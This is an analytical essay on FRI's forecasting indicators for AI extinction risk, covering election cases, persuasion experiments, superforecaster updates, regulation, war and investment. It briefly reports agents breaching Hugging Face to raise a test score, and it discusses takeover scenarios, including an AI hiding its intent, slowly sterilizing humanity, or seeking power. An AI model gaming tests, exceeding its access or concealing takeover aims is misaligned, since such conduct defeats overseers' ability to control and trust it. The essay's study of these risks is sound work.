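Romania's 2024 presidential vote is probably the best-known case of a court blaming technology for distorting an election. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, unexpectedly won the first round in November. Romanian intelligence documents described a coordinated campaign for him on TikTok, and on December 6 the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The court's reasons included the undisclosed use of digital technology and artificial intelligence in the campaign.

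Even if AI heavily influenced that election, the result doesn't count, because people ran the campaign and wanted Georgescu to win. TikTok's recommendation algorithm comes closer but doesn't qualify either. It is an AI system that determined how widely the videos spread, possibly without anyone at TikTok instructing it to favor him. But it was built to show people whatever keeps them watching and has no aim concerning an election, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the AI act "intentionally".

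Faked recordings do not meet FRI's wording, for the same reason the Romanian campaign does not. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. A political consultant admitted to arranging the calls. No publicly known case met the wording by the end of 2025, and none appears to have met it since. The question is **open**. The wording also requires that AI's influence be "found", so influence that nobody noticed would not count, but it does not specify who must find it.

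There is much better evidence that AI could sway voters if someone used it to. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk with chatbots that argued for a candidate in a national election. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

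In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more impressive because people had to give up money, not just change an answer on a survey.

Effects of this size could decide a close election if they lasted and reached enough voters, which is a lot to assume. People in the experiments agreed to the conversation, while real voters can ignore a chatbot or hear from one on the other side. More importantly for FRI's question, the researchers chose what the AI should argue for. The experiments are therefore evidence that AI can persuade voters, but not that an AI system would try to change an election without being asked. Even the agents that breached Hugging Face were trying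 to get a better test score, not a political result.

### Whether demonstrated harm comes too late

One objection is that these indicators are useless as warnings. An AI system that can kill ten thousand people, more than three times the toll of the September 11 attacks, may already be too capable to stop, and a system that intended to take over would have good reason to avoid smaller attacks that might reveal its intentions.

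Blake, although a skeptic, raised a possibility that strengthens this objection. An essentially immortal AI would have no need to rush, and might sterilize humanity slowly instead of killing everyone at once. There might then be no sudden mass deaths to notice. An FRI moderator replied that an AI trying to maximize something could have reasons to hurry, since the expansion of the universe keeps putting resources out of reach and humans might build a rival.

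The forecasts also suggest that a disaster by 2030 would be an unreliable warning. Multiplying the skeptics' 3% chance of a warning shot by their 0.25% estimate afterwards gives 0.0075%, which is less than a tenth of their starting 0.1%. So most of the extinction risk they saw lay in futures with no such disaster by 2030. The same calculation for the concerned group gives about 5.4 percentage points, or a little under a quarter of their total. (Both figures combine separate medians, so they are only approximate, and warnings could still come after 2030.)

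The skeptics, who distrust thought experiments, reply that demonstrated harm is what should count. They also expected AI to develop slowly enough for people to learn from accidents. Ume, who was in the concerned group, fairly summarized their view: dangers will become apparent before they are critical, and people can address them then. This is reasonable if progress is slow. A disaster in 2029 would leave more than four centuries to respond if AI displaces humans as the main force in the world in 2450, the skeptics' median date, but only 16 years if it does so in 2045, the concerned group's date.

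The skeptics also did not propose waiting for mass deaths before doing anything. One wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%. On that view, the disasters would test a belief about extinction, but governments should act well before the results are known. This answers much of the objection, but it also makes it less clear what would change in practice if a skeptic's estimate rose to 1.3%.

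Smaller events would have made better warnings. FRI could have asked whether an AI system acting autonomously would kill ten people, or 100, by 2030. Such an event is more likely than a disaster with 10,000 deaths and would leave more time to respond. Only the cyberattack question has a casualty threshold that low, and the deaths it counts need not involve AI.

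## Superforecasters raising their own estimates

The skeptics' two highest-ranked indicators don't require an AI system to do anything. Both are about what superforecasters will believe in 2030.

### The two questions

For the first, FRI would ask the superforecasters from its 2022 tournament, the XPT, again in 2030 how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The question resolves yes if their median answer is at least 5%, about thirteen times the 2022 median of 0.38%. One version of the question uses "AI X-risk" instead of extinction, which could matter because the same people's median for a broader AI catastrophe was already 2.13%. But that version also cites the 0.38% figure, so FRI evidently meant extinction.

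The second question concerns a panel of the 20 most accurate superforecasters. It resolves yes if, by 2030, their median forecast gives at least a 90% chance that a technology capable of causing human extinction will exist by 2100. The technology doesn't have to involve AI.

| Question | Skeptics: chance | If yes | If no | Concerned: chance | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 30% | 28% | 16.67% |
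| Panel expects lethal technology | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 40% | 25% | 25% |

The first row is unusual because a "no" would also be informative. A skeptic who starts at 0.1% might give a "yes" a 5% chance and expect to raise their estimate to 1% if it happened. Half of that skeptic's estimated risk (5% of 1%, or 0.05%) comes from futures where their peers have become worried by 2030. If that doesn't happen, their estimate has to fall to about 0.053%. By the same calculation, less than a tenth of the skeptics' estimated risk came from futures with a major AI-caused disaster by 2030. They apparently thought that if AI was going to be dangerous, people like them would probably notice early and without mass deaths.

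Rosenberg and colleagues identify the first question's score of 160 millionths as that of one person, Gus, who was in the middle of the group on both measures of information. The score is less typical than it looks because Gus started at 0.5%, and a higher starting estimate allows a higher score. For someone who started at 0.1%, the same 1.15% of the maximum would be only about 39 millionths, still well above the 7.2 millionths for the question on lethal technology.

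FRI discarded four sets of answers to this question, which may also have affected the result. A skeptic at 0.1% who would adopt their peers' 5% if the outcome happened can't coherently give that outcome more than a 2% chance. Anyone who planned to defer completely, but gave a yes the median skeptic's 5% chance, would therefore have failed FRI's coherence check. So the discarded answers may have come from the people who would have raised their estimates the most, in which case the published figures understate how much this question mattered, or the answers may just have been careless.

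### Evidence or deference

An obvious objection is that this indicator is circular. Superforecasters said they would raise their estimates if superforecasters raised theirs, and nine of the skeptics belong to the group whose median would decide the question. They could all wait for each other and never change their estimates, or a few could change theirs for poor reasons and the rest could follow.

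Rosenberg and colleagues consider two ways that peers who change their minds could influence someone. The person might defer to them because they are peers, or might infer that surprising new information has come to light. FRI thinks the second is more likely here, but it lists separating the two as future work, so this is only an interpretation.

The interpretation is still sensible, because nobody can list in advance every event that would alarm them, and FRI's other questions covered only a few dozen possibilities. A question about trusted peers can also reflect news that nobody thought to ask about, which probably explains why it scored better than any question about a specific event.

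The skeptics' answers are also evidence against pure deference. If the typical superforecaster's estimate rose to 5% or more, the median skeptic's would rise to only 1%. If all superforecasters responded to each other this way, deference alone could not raise their median to 5%, and at least half of them would need some other reason to go that high.

Some deference happened during the study. The skeptic who doubled their forecast to be closer to other people's gave "Wisdom of the crowds" as the reason. Such deference may be reasonable. When FRI later checked the XPT's short-run forecasts, the median of the participants' answers was more accurate than a typical individual by about one standard deviation. But taking a median mostly cancels errors that differ from person to person, so it would not correct any blind spot about AI that superforecasters share.

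The concerned group gave a yes a 30% chance, six times the skeptics' figure. This was coherent because they thought superforecasters were wrong and might come to realize it. A superforecaster whose own estimate is 0.38% can coherently give at most a 7.6% chance to that estimate reaching 5%, so the skeptics' 5% was already fairly close to the limit.

The question is much less useful as a warning, because it depends on a survey in 2030 and a yes wouldn't show what had gone wrong. It also overlaps with most of the other indicators. A skeptic who had already raised their estimate because of a METR finding, for example, shouldn't raise it again when the survey shows that other superforecasters did the same.

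### Why lethal technology mattered

A technology that made it much easier to kill everyone would remove one of the skeptics' main reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, whatever they thought about AI's goals.

Blake explained the reasoning in a discussion with an FRI moderator, who had asked whether Blake doubted that AI would have the means to cause extinction or doubted that it would have the intent. Blake was concerned about both roughly equally. In a theoretical sense the means already existed, because humanity could build several times as many nuclear weapons and detonate them all at once. But a project like that "would hardly go unnoticed and uncontested". Blake worried more about something relatively easy to build and release without raising an alarm, such as an extremely deadly new virus, a poison or some kind of nanotechnology. Blake thought people could probably build AI capable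 of producing such a thing eventually, but probably not within the 77 years left in the century. (Blake meant technology that could kill everyone. Blake expected people to push the limits of technology that could kill many people and also make money.)

Ash added that inventions, including lethal ones designed by AI, take time to deploy. If the first such weapon appeared in 2095, it might have little time to cause extinction by 2100.

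The question doesn't capture these distinctions well, because it requires only that a technology with "the capability of causing human extinction" will exist. It leaves open how many people would need to cooperate, how long it would take and whether anyone could stop it. A panelist who counted a vastly expanded nuclear arsenal might answer 90% today, while one who had in mind a pathogen that a single person could release might answer 20%. The panel could therefore reach 90% by agreeing on a looser definition, without learning anything new about weapons or AI.

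If the answer were yes, the median skeptic's estimate would be only 0.75%. Even if the means to kill everyone were nearly certain to exist, the skeptics thought AI would almost certainly not cause extinction. If the separate medians are a fair guide, the difficulty of killing everyone lowers their estimates by roughly a factor of four. The two groups' medians differed by a factor of more than 100, so doubts about AI's goals and confidence in human control must explain most of the rest.

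This question had no value for the median concerned participant, whose estimate would be 25% whatever the answer. People who already assume that a superintelligence will find a means of mass killing don't learn much from a forecast that such means will exist. Xander, in that group, already thought a superintelligent AI would find it easy to kill more than 90% of people. Riley expected that a system misaligned enough to kill 60% of humanity would probably be misaligned enough to kill everyone.

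### How the superforecasters' 2022 predictions turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) summarizes results for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, on subjects that include AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The tournament's 169 participants made these forecasts in 2022, before GPT-4 was released.

They underestimated AI progress on four questions. Three were about how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

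| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late, while the experts' was 2030. If forecasters answer enough questions, a few outcomes they gave a 2% chance will happen, so one such miss proves little. Four misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck, although they aren't independent, because faster general progress in language models would have affected all four.

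Superforecasters sometimes expect too much change. They and the experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

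In each of these cases the superforecasters predicted less change than the experts did. This made them more accurate about climate technology and less accurate about AI, which may be part of why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions.

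Accuracy on these questions had essentially no relationship with beliefs about long-run risk, which is the finding that matters most for the skeptics. FRI compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates for several threats to humanity and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant.

The superforecasters' error on the Olympiad is therefore not enough reason to dismiss their low extinction estimates, and their general record is not a reason to trust those estimates. However, the accuracy scores cover hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the correlation doesn't show whether the people who did best on the AI questions were more worried about AI.

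More of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Newer forecasts about AI timelines

FRI now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts and superforecasters repeatedly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), an FRI report on a survey from that April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

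Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts do, at least on this question. In the XPT, they gave less than half as much probability as the experts to what AI actually achieved. The comparison with the XPT is loose because the panels contain different people and the questions define different milestones.

None of this is an estimate of extinction risk. A forecaster can expect very capable AI this century and still think it will almost certainly not kill everyone, as the 2023 skeptics did. As of October 2026, there appears to be no newer public median for extinction risk from the XPT superforecasters, and no public forecast on lethal technology from a panel of 20. Both indicators are **open**.

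### Disputes over how FRI words its questions

An earlier LEAP question drew criticism relevant to any comparison between surveys. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and estimated what percentage of panelists would, at that time, choose each as the best match for reality. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

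Critics pointed out in late 2025 that the question asked what share of panelists would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who expects 30% of panelists to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure. It was also unclear how to answer if you saw a 51% chance of spectacular progress that every panelist would recognize and a 49% chance of almost none. A survey co-author initially defended calling the answers probabilities, because the method uses panelists' collective judgment in place of an objective outcome. FRI then changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics were right, so the 23% figure should not be used as a forecast of how likely rapid progress is.

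They also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher. Panelists had no option for less progress than that. The author replied that panelists who expected less could still pick "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Putting a scenario at the bottom of a scale may still influence how much progress people regard as normal. But the complaint that the programming part was too ambitious looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because AI has improved a great deal at long programming tasks.

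The 2023 questions about superforecasters avoid the first problem, since they ask for the probability that a median will pass a fixed threshold, but they are more exposed to the effects of answer format. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey on extinction, the median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The LEAP author described this as a problem with measuring very small probabilities, separate from the usual effects of phrasing. That may be correct, but the skeptics' top indicator depends on measuring a very small probability. Superforecasters are more practiced with such numbers and would presumably be less affected. Even so, if FRI uses a different format in 2030 than it did in 2022, part of any change in their estimates could come from the format.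 FRI has said that it is working on better methods for low-probability forecasts, so the format may well change.

### Whether the missed predictions should have raised the skeptics' estimates

The skeptics can fairly say they answered this question in advance. The median skeptic saw no value in most questions about AI capabilities as indicators of extinction risk, including one on solving a famous open problem in mathematics. If solving that problem wouldn't have changed their estimates, a gold medal in a contest for school students shouldn't either.

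The skeptics' median estimate of 0.12% at the end of the 2023 study also already took into account some of the surprise at AI's progress. GPT-4 came out shortly before the study began, and when FRI asked the skeptics for the concerned group's best arguments, Hank and James both mentioned that AI had progressed faster than expected.

But some of their reasons for thinking extinction unlikely depended on timing. James argued that it would take a long time to build AGI, more time for it to become misaligned and longer still for it to kill everyone. He said his view would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later. On this argument, if AGI arrives sooner, more of the century is left for the later steps, so the estimate of extinction risk by 2100 should rise. The skeptics also said they would be less worried if AI investment collapsed, so unexpectedly fast progress would presumably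 make them more worried.

A rough calculation shows how far they might have moved. Suppose a skeptic whose estimate was 0.1% had given 2% weight to the XPT experts' overall view of AI, including their 3% estimate of extinction risk, and 98% to a less worried view, with a risk of about 0.04%. The experts had thought the Olympiad result 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had. By Bayes' rule, the result should raise the weight on the experts' view to about 7%, and the skeptic's estimate to 0.25%. Treating all four AI results as independent would raise the estimate to about 1.7%, but they clearly aren't, so the right answer on these assumptions is probably much nearer 0.25%.

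The calculation assumes that being right about the speed of AI makes someone more likely to be right about its dangers. FRI's correlations don't support that assumption, and skeptics could reasonably reject it. The Olympiad result is weak evidence about whether an AI would try to harm people or whether anyone could stop it. Still, doubling or tripling their estimates seems more defensible than leaving them unchanged, because timing was part of the skeptics' case. The new estimates would still be far below the 5% in their top-ranked indicator.

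## Regulation, geopolitics and investment

Eleven of FRI's questions are about what governments, voters and investors will do by around 2030. These questions include most of the indicators that would make a skeptic less worried.

| Event | Skeptics: chance | If yes | If no | Skeptics more / less / equally worried after a yes | Concerned: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires testing before deployment | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 / 3 / 7 | 80% |
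| US adopts 4 of 12 policies (flash) | 15% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0 / 6 / 4 | 65% |
| US adopts 5 of 12 policies (in-depth) | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0 / 6 / 5 | 36% |
| Safety body includes US and China | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 2 / 8 / 1 | 25% |
| Enforced six-month pause | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 2 / 2 / 5 | 5% |
| 15% of Americans call AI the top problem | 5% | 0.13% | 0.12% | 7 / 1 / 3 | 5% |
| Partisan split over AI | 20% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 1 / 1 / 9 | 20% |
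| Top-four lab in a non-democracy | 20% | 0.18% | 0.21% | 3 / 1 / 5 | 10% |
| War between major powers | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 4 / 4 / 3 | 11.5% |
| Armed conflict between China and Taiwan | 25% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 3 / 1 / 6 | 30% |
| AI investment falls to a quarter of 2021 level | 5% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 1 / 5 / 3 | 12% |

The counts of people come from the appendix where Rosenberg and colleagues seem to have swapped some row labels. The table corrects the rows for the safety body, the four policies and the war, based on how many people answered each question.

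These counts are often a better guide than the medians. Six of the ten skeptics who answered the question about a conflict over Taiwan wouldn't change their estimates at all, so the question's median value was zero. Judging by the medians alone, though, such a conflict appears to double the median skeptic's estimate. For someone whose answers matched those medians, the question's value would be about 29 millionths, enough for second place in the skeptics' ranking.

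### Why a new law is hard to read

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who would be more worried after a strict AI law passed doesn't necessarily think the law is harmful. For example, a law Congress passed in 2028 might make AI safer, but Congress might also have passed it because something alarming happened in 2027.

The passage of an AI law can easily be a reason to raise the estimated risk of catastrophe, even if the law reduces that risk, because Congress is more likely to act if AI looks frightening. In a hypothetical example, AI has a 10% chance of turning out to be frightening by 2028. If it does, the risk of catastrophe is 0.8% without a law, and Congress has an 80% chance of passing one. If AI looks harmless, the risk without a law is 0.05%, and the chance of a law is 10%. The law halves the risk in both cases. The overall estimate today is then about 0.09%, and it should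 rise to 0.20% if the law passes and fall to 0.07% if it doesn't.

None of the skeptics would be more worried if the US adopted either package of policies, and six would be less worried in each case. Some had already come to expect regulation. Kim thought governments were paying attention after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and would care more as AI grew more powerful. Riley, in the concerned group, replied that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

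James expected humanity to react like an immune system if AI did something bad, so a bad event alone wasn't enough to raise his forecast. He also described a "warning paradox", in which his own forecast was low partly because safety researchers' forecasts were high. His reasoning is coherent, but if every alarming event is also a reason to expect better safeguards, it's hard to say what would alarm him other than seeing those safeguards fail.

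FRI didn't ask for separate estimates for a law that followed a disaster and one that didn't, so nobody can separate the two effects in the answers. A question about a law that passes without any serious AI accident would have been much easier to interpret.

### Testing before deployment

The flash question on testing is whether the US government will introduce a regulation by 2030 requiring AI systems to be tested before deployment. The two groups' median forecasts, 10% and 80%, are further apart than on any other question in the study, but the answer would not change the typical member's estimate of extinction risk in either group.

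One likely reason is that the skeptics expected testing anyway. One wrote that testers and hackers, including some working for governments, would severely test any critical system. Someone who believes this would expect a legal requirement to add little. The wording is also weak, since it sets no standard for the tests and no consequence for a system that fails.

The question was **open** at the end of 2025 and still is, because only a mandatory federal rule that applies before deployment would count. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of any safety tests they ran, but didn't require them to run tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws, so neither counts. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach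 to catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026.

The White House accord of September 2026 is federal but not mandatory, so the companies that signed it can ignore it without breaking any law. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

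Europe has gone further. Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. American companies that sell in Europe have to comply, so their models may face compulsory testing even if the question never resolves yes. The EU has delayed other parts of the act, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the new dates for the rules on high-risk uses.

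In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. FRI didn't specify whose deployments count, so the memo could qualify on a very literal reading. But a memo about the government's own software isn't what most people mean by regulation, and the forecasters are unlikely to have had it in mind.

### Twelve policies, counted twice

Both of the broader regulation questions use a list by Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He worked at Open Philanthropy, and he had written two years earlier that it was difficult to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. His ideas were:

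- export controls on frontier models
- security features built into advanced chips
- tracking of those chips, and licenses for large clusters of them
- licenses to develop frontier models
- information security requirements
- testing requirements
- funding for research on alignment and evaluation
- funding for research on defensive information security
- an antitrust exemption for companies cooperating on safety
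- incident reporting
- clearer legal liability for harm
- ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly

In the flash version, the question is whether at least four "are being implemented" by 2030. In the in-depth version, it is whether the federal government will "have formally implemented" at least five by December 31, 2030. If it's unclear whether that has happened, a panel of experienced forecasters decides, and each side recommends the same number of panelists.

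The skeptics' probability rose from 15% to 50% between the two versions, while the concerned group's fell from 65% to 36%. The in-depth version allows up to a year longer but requires an extra policy, and neither change explains why the skeptics' estimate would end up higher than the concerned group's. Perhaps, after an hour reading the list, some skeptics noticed how easy a few items were and some concerned participants noticed how hard the rest were.

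The skeptics' in-depth medians are consistent with each other, however. An even chance of ending at 0.10% if the policies pass or 0.14% if they don't averages to 0.12%, their final estimate. This is a rare case in which the median skeptic would become more worried if nothing happened. The concerned group's median would also go to about 28% without the policies, compared with 18% if they passed. All eleven concerned participants would be less worried if the policies passed. One of them had already gone from 21% to 18% during the study, after deciding that the EU and US would probably adopt some rules that meaningfully reduced the risk.

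So far, the answer for the US looks closer to no. The government funds some research on AI safety and on defensive security, which a generous panel might count as satisfying two of the ideas. Most of the others would require new laws or binding rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration moved to rescind them that May.

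That reversal could affect the two versions differently because of their wording. A repealed rule isn't "being implemented", so it doesn't count toward the flash version, but a panel could say that the government had "formally implemented" it at some point. Even if the panel counted repealed rules, it probably wouldn't reach five. Both versions are **open**.

### A safety body and a pause

FRI's proposed international body would need a budget of at least $20 million and both the US and China as members. Its explicit purpose would be to promote standards for AI development and verify that members followed them. A panel of leaders from alignment organizations would also have to agree that the body's own leaders understood existential risk from AI.

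This indicator ranked fifth among the skeptics, although a yes would lower the median estimate by only 0.02 percentage points compared with a no. It ranked that high because ten of the eleven skeptics would change their estimates at least slightly, whereas many of the more dramatic events would leave half the group's estimates unchanged. For someone whose answers matched the medians, the indicator's value would be about 1.0 millionths, close to the published 1.3.

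The closest thing to such a body is a dialogue between the US and China, which has no members, budget or power to verify anything. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two governments had agreed to the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, which looks more like what FRI described, but there is no sign that the US has joined. The question was **open** at the end of 2025 and remains so, though the dialogue makes a yes seem slightly more plausible.

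The question on a pause requires that "enforced international agreements" stop AI capabilities research for at least six months. FRI calls a pause a green flag for the skeptics because their median risk estimate would fall from 0.10% to 0.09%. That label is generous, since five of the nine who answered wouldn't change their estimates, two would raise them, and two would lower them.

Six months is less than 1% of the time that remained before 2100, so the delay alone could hardly justify lowering an estimate by a tenth. Anyone who would lower theirs that much was presumably influenced more by the prospect of rival governments enforcing an agreement. But a pause might also mean that something had frightened those governments into it.

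No such agreement exists, so this question is also **open**. The pauses at AI companies in 2026 were not international agreements and did not last six months. Trump said in September that the US is "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026).

### Public opinion

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. FRI's question is whether at least 15% of respondents will name AI if Gallup releases such a poll on January 1, 2030. This is a high threshold because respondents get no list to choose from, and usually only subjects such as the economy, immigration and the government reach it.

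Seven of the eleven skeptics would be more worried if the answer were yes, but the group's median estimate of extinction risk would be only 0.13%, compared with 0.12% if it were no. They apparently saw widespread alarm mainly as a sign that something had gone wrong. This is hard to reconcile with James's paradox, in which alarm reduces the risk. Of the five members of the concerned group who answered, two would be more worried and three less.

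FRI asks whether, by January 1, 2030, supporters of one party will be at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority for the president and Congress. The question is modeled on the partisan divide over the environment. In a 2020 Pew poll, 85% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called protecting the environment a top priority. Nine of the eleven skeptics thought the answer to FRI's question was irrelevant to extinction.

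Both questions depend on polls in 2030, so they are **open**. The parties had not clearly split over AI by the end of 2025. Pew found that year that about half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited about AI, though people can be concerned about AI without considering it a top priority. Republican politicians also disagree with each other. In September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI while Trump was rejecting new guardrails.

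### War and the leading labs

A war between major powers would raise the concerned group's median estimate to 40%, while four skeptics would be more worried, four less worried and three neither. One skeptic argued that a military AI race might not increase the risk, because companies would race to build advanced AI anyway. They said that separate military systems, poorly connected to the rest of the world, could also be a barrier to a commercial system that tried to seize power. This argument assumes that the military systems stay under control.

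The question is **open**, and its criteria are very narrow. At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia must officially declare war on each other for at least a year. The US last formally declared war in 1942, and Russia called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". A catastrophic war could therefore fail to count, so a "no" resolution would be less reassuring than it sounds.

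An armed conflict between China and Taiwan by January 1, 2030 would be enough to resolve the Taiwan question as "yes". FRI collected no detailed reasons for these forecasts. A conflict could plausibly lower extinction risk by slowing AI down, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, or raise it by making governments less willing to cooperate or take precautions. Chinese military exercises around the island don't count as armed conflict, and this question is also **open**.

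FRI also asked whether, by 2030, a panel of experts would judge that one of the top four AI labs is in a non-democracy. The skeptics' medians imply that a yes would make them slightly less worried, but of the nine who answered, three would be more worried and only one less. This mismatch is another artifact of taking each median separately.

A Chinese company would be the most likely to qualify. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026) reports that Xiaomi claims a score of 46.3 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably take the first three places. The question is **open** because it depends on which company comes fourth, and a panel could reasonably disagree about that.

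### A collapse in investment

Of the indicators considered, a fall in annual global corporate investment in AI to 25% or less of its 2021 level would lower the skeptics' estimates of extinction risk the most, to a median of 0.05%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful, but only after 2100, so anything that slowed its development would make them more confident that the danger would not arrive before then.

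A skeptic could therefore halve their estimate for this century without thinking humanity any safer in the long run. Blake mentioned giving a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform, twenty times Blake's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2100. (It isn't clear whether the 4% covered only AI.)

Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, the source FRI named, put investment in 2021 at about $276 billion, so the threshold is about $69 billion. Later editions revised the 2021 figure upward, which would raise the threshold to around $90 billion. The index put investment in 2024 at about $252 billion, so the question was **open** at the end of 2025 and far from resolving yes.

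It looks further away now. Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*, September 2026), which would be a third or more of the threshold from one company. Tom's Hardware put the planned 2026 capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at $725 billion, much of it for AI data centers (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

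That $725 billion doesn't count toward FRI's measure, which covers acquisitions, stakes in companies, private funding and share offerings. If investors abandoned AI startups while the largest companies kept building data centers out of their own profits, the question could resolve yes without AI development slowing much. A skeptic who then cut their estimate to 0.05% would be relying on a measure that missed the companies' continued spending.

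## Indicators from the conditional trees study

Participants in the 2023 debate came up with indicators while arguing with each other. FRI also tried a more systematic method in a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. It interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds about extinction from AI, then asked a group of superforecasters how much each event would change theirs. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

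The project wasn't an independent check on the 2023 findings, because all eight superforecasters who rated the events had just taken part in the debate as skeptics. The eleven experts who rated them came from FRI's list of candidates for the concerned group.

### How to build a conditional tree

A conditional tree is a diagram of events that might lead to some final outcome, with an estimate of how much each event would change the outcome's probability. In an hour-long interview, each person first gave their probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. They then named an event that they thought was at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and that would raise their estimate a lot. Supposing that it had happened, they named another for about 2050, and then a third for about 2070. The dates varied, and people who were already very worried sometimes named reassuring events instead.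 FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

One interviewee, whose questions carry the label CX, described this branch:

- By 2030, AI locks many people out of some important part of their lives, for example by putting them on a blacklist, and the response is inadequate.
- By 2050, AI systems control a lot of things in the physical world, with lethal consequences, and the response is still inadequate.
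- By 2070, there is no aligned AGI.

FRI's staff turned these ideas into questions with precise criteria. For the second, AI must cause, within a year, more than a million deaths that no human in charge of it intended. A panel must also conclude, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster by less than 10%.

The 24 interviews produced 75 questions. The first question in the CX branch ranked highest for 2030 in both groups, the second ranked highest overall among superforecasters, and the third ranked highest overall among experts. The study's main results therefore depend heavily on questions that one person thought of in an hour.

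FRI asked the superforecasters to estimate probabilities for a whole tree, covering every combination of answers to four high-scoring questions. Seven answered in early 2024. Their average estimate of extinction risk was initially 0.94%. They gave a 2.8% chance that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030 and that AI would then kill more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. If all of that happened, they put the risk of extinction at 6.2%.

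If all four events happened, including the lockout by 2030 and the shutdown of a power-seeking system by 2050, their estimate would be 10.7 times as high, or about 10%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%. This is the best evidence on how these skeptics would react to several such events together, since FRI didn't ask about combinations in the 2023 study. Multiplying the average increases from the four separate questions gives a factor of about 1,400, which is impossible for someone starting at 0.94%. Outliers inflate those averages, but the superforecasters probably also saw the four events as overlapping evidence.

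### A different long-run question

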